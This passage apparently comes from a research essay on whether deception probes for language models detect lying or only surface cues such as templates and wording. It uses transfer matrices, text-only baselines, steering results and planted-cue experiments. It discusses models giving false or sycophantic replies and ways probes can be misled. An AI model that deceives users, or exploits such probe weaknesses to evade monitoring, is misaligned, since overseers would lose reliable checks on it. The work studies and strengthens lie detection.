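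The most direct test uses two sets of matched examples. One set varies the cue and keeps the behavior fixed, and the other varies the behavior and keeps the cue fixed. In the first worked example, where A's probe was (2, 2) and B's was (2, 0), normalized transfer was 0.707 in both directions and revealed nothing about the template. Matched examples with the same differences would reveal it at once:

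| Probe | Only the template differs | Only deception differs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Trained on B | 0.5 | 0.921 |

Researchers can also use matched examples to distinguish deception from formal writing, which no transfer matrix can do. They wrote the examples, so they know what they changed, but they can still change something else by accident, such as the length of the reply. Keeping the reply identical, as in the test with false denials of knowledge, removes wording as a possible cue.

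If the probe relies on the suspected cue, removing that cue from the training data should change the transfer matrix predictably. In the version of the worked example where the template has variance 9 in B, erasing the template feature and retraining should raise the A-to-B score from 0.673 to 0.921 and lower the A-to-A score from 0.977 to 0.921. The direction to erase should come from matched examples that differ only in the cue. In A, the template and deception always occur together, so erasing the difference between A's classes would remove both.

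Researchers can also break the link between cue and label by adding training data. Von Klinski and colleagues started with a lie probe that scored 0.105 on their test where the true answer disobeys the instruction. They added a third subject and questions whose prompt orders a wrong answer, and labeled the replies to those questions by whether they were true. The new probe scored 1.000, which is unsurprising because the new data were designed to separate truth from obedience. The AUROC for separating true from false replies under the same persona prompt also rose, from 0.885 to 0.976. This is better evidence because the training data contained no such personas.

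Ruling out one cue doesn't rule out others. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for suspected cues, but only 0.171 on the persona replies.

### A transfer matrix from the text alone

A cheap way to find out whether wording could explain a matrix is to fill in a second one with classifiers that read only the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls each such score a transfer floor. Garg trained classifiers on words and short strings of letters, and compared them with published truth probes for two sizes of Llama 2. The scores are accuracies, with chance at 0.50:

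| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City statements, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City statements | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" statements | "Smaller than" statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

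In the first two rows, the probes must use something that the text classifier didn't learn. In the last row, wording alone predicts a complete inversion, because the numbers that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B probe's result is almost a complete inversion, so this probe may depend on the same cue. The 70B probe's result is close to chance.

If classifiers trained only on the text show the same asymmetry in transfer as the probes, the asymmetry doesn't require a concept of deception. If they don't show it, that is weaker evidence that such a concept is involved, because a probe can use a cue that simple word counts miss, such as the topic of a question phrased in unfamiliar words. The text classifiers should receive everything the model reads, including the system prompt, because activations in the reply can carry information from the prompt.

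### Steering answers a different question

Steering can't identify what a probe detects, since the direction that steers best may not be the one that detects best, as in Luikham's study. Two measures of the same steering experiment can also give conflicting results. Bajwa and Poesio added a sycophancy direction while the model answered users who had made arithmetic mistakes. At one strength, a judge model's rating of sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, but the steered model became less inclined to judge sample conversations as sycophantic. The steered replies were also much less coherent. A steering test therefore needs its own advance prediction of which behavior should change and by how much compared with random directions.

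### Planting cues to test the inference

Researchers could measure how reliable these inferences are by planting cues. They would start with several datasets of verified lies and honest replies, and add a cue to some of them, such as a stock opening phrase that goes with the deceptive label 95 percent of the time. Others would get no cue, but would have fewer examples, noisier labels or harder cases. Analysts who see only the transfer matrix would then say which datasets contain a cue and how confident they are.

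Ruling out other causes would be hard even with a strong cue. Suppose a planted phrase shifts the activations as much as deception does, agrees with the label 95 percent of the time in A, and is unrelated to it in B. The formula gives about 0.83 from A to B and 0.92 from B to A, almost the same scores as in the example with unequal training sets and no cue. Only the diagonal scores distinguish the two cases, since A's probe scores about 0.97 on A with the planted cue and 0.84 with the small training set.

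The closest existing experiment appears to be *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026). It added textures to images so that the texture predicted the label with a chosen reliability, then trained probes on seven fixed vision models. When texture and object conflicted, accuracy fell from 0.569 with an unreliable texture to 0.114 with a perfectly reliable one, and the share of answers that followed the texture rose from 0.049 to 0.855. So probes pick up planted cues more strongly as the cues become more reliable. But the experiment tested directly for a known cue, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have found that cue from a transfer matrix.

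A study of planted cues in language models could add the other tests one at a time, first the text-only matrix and then the matched examples, and measure how much each improves the analysts' answers. Analysts who see only the scores should do no better than chance at naming the cue, but they might still do well at identifying which dataset contains it.
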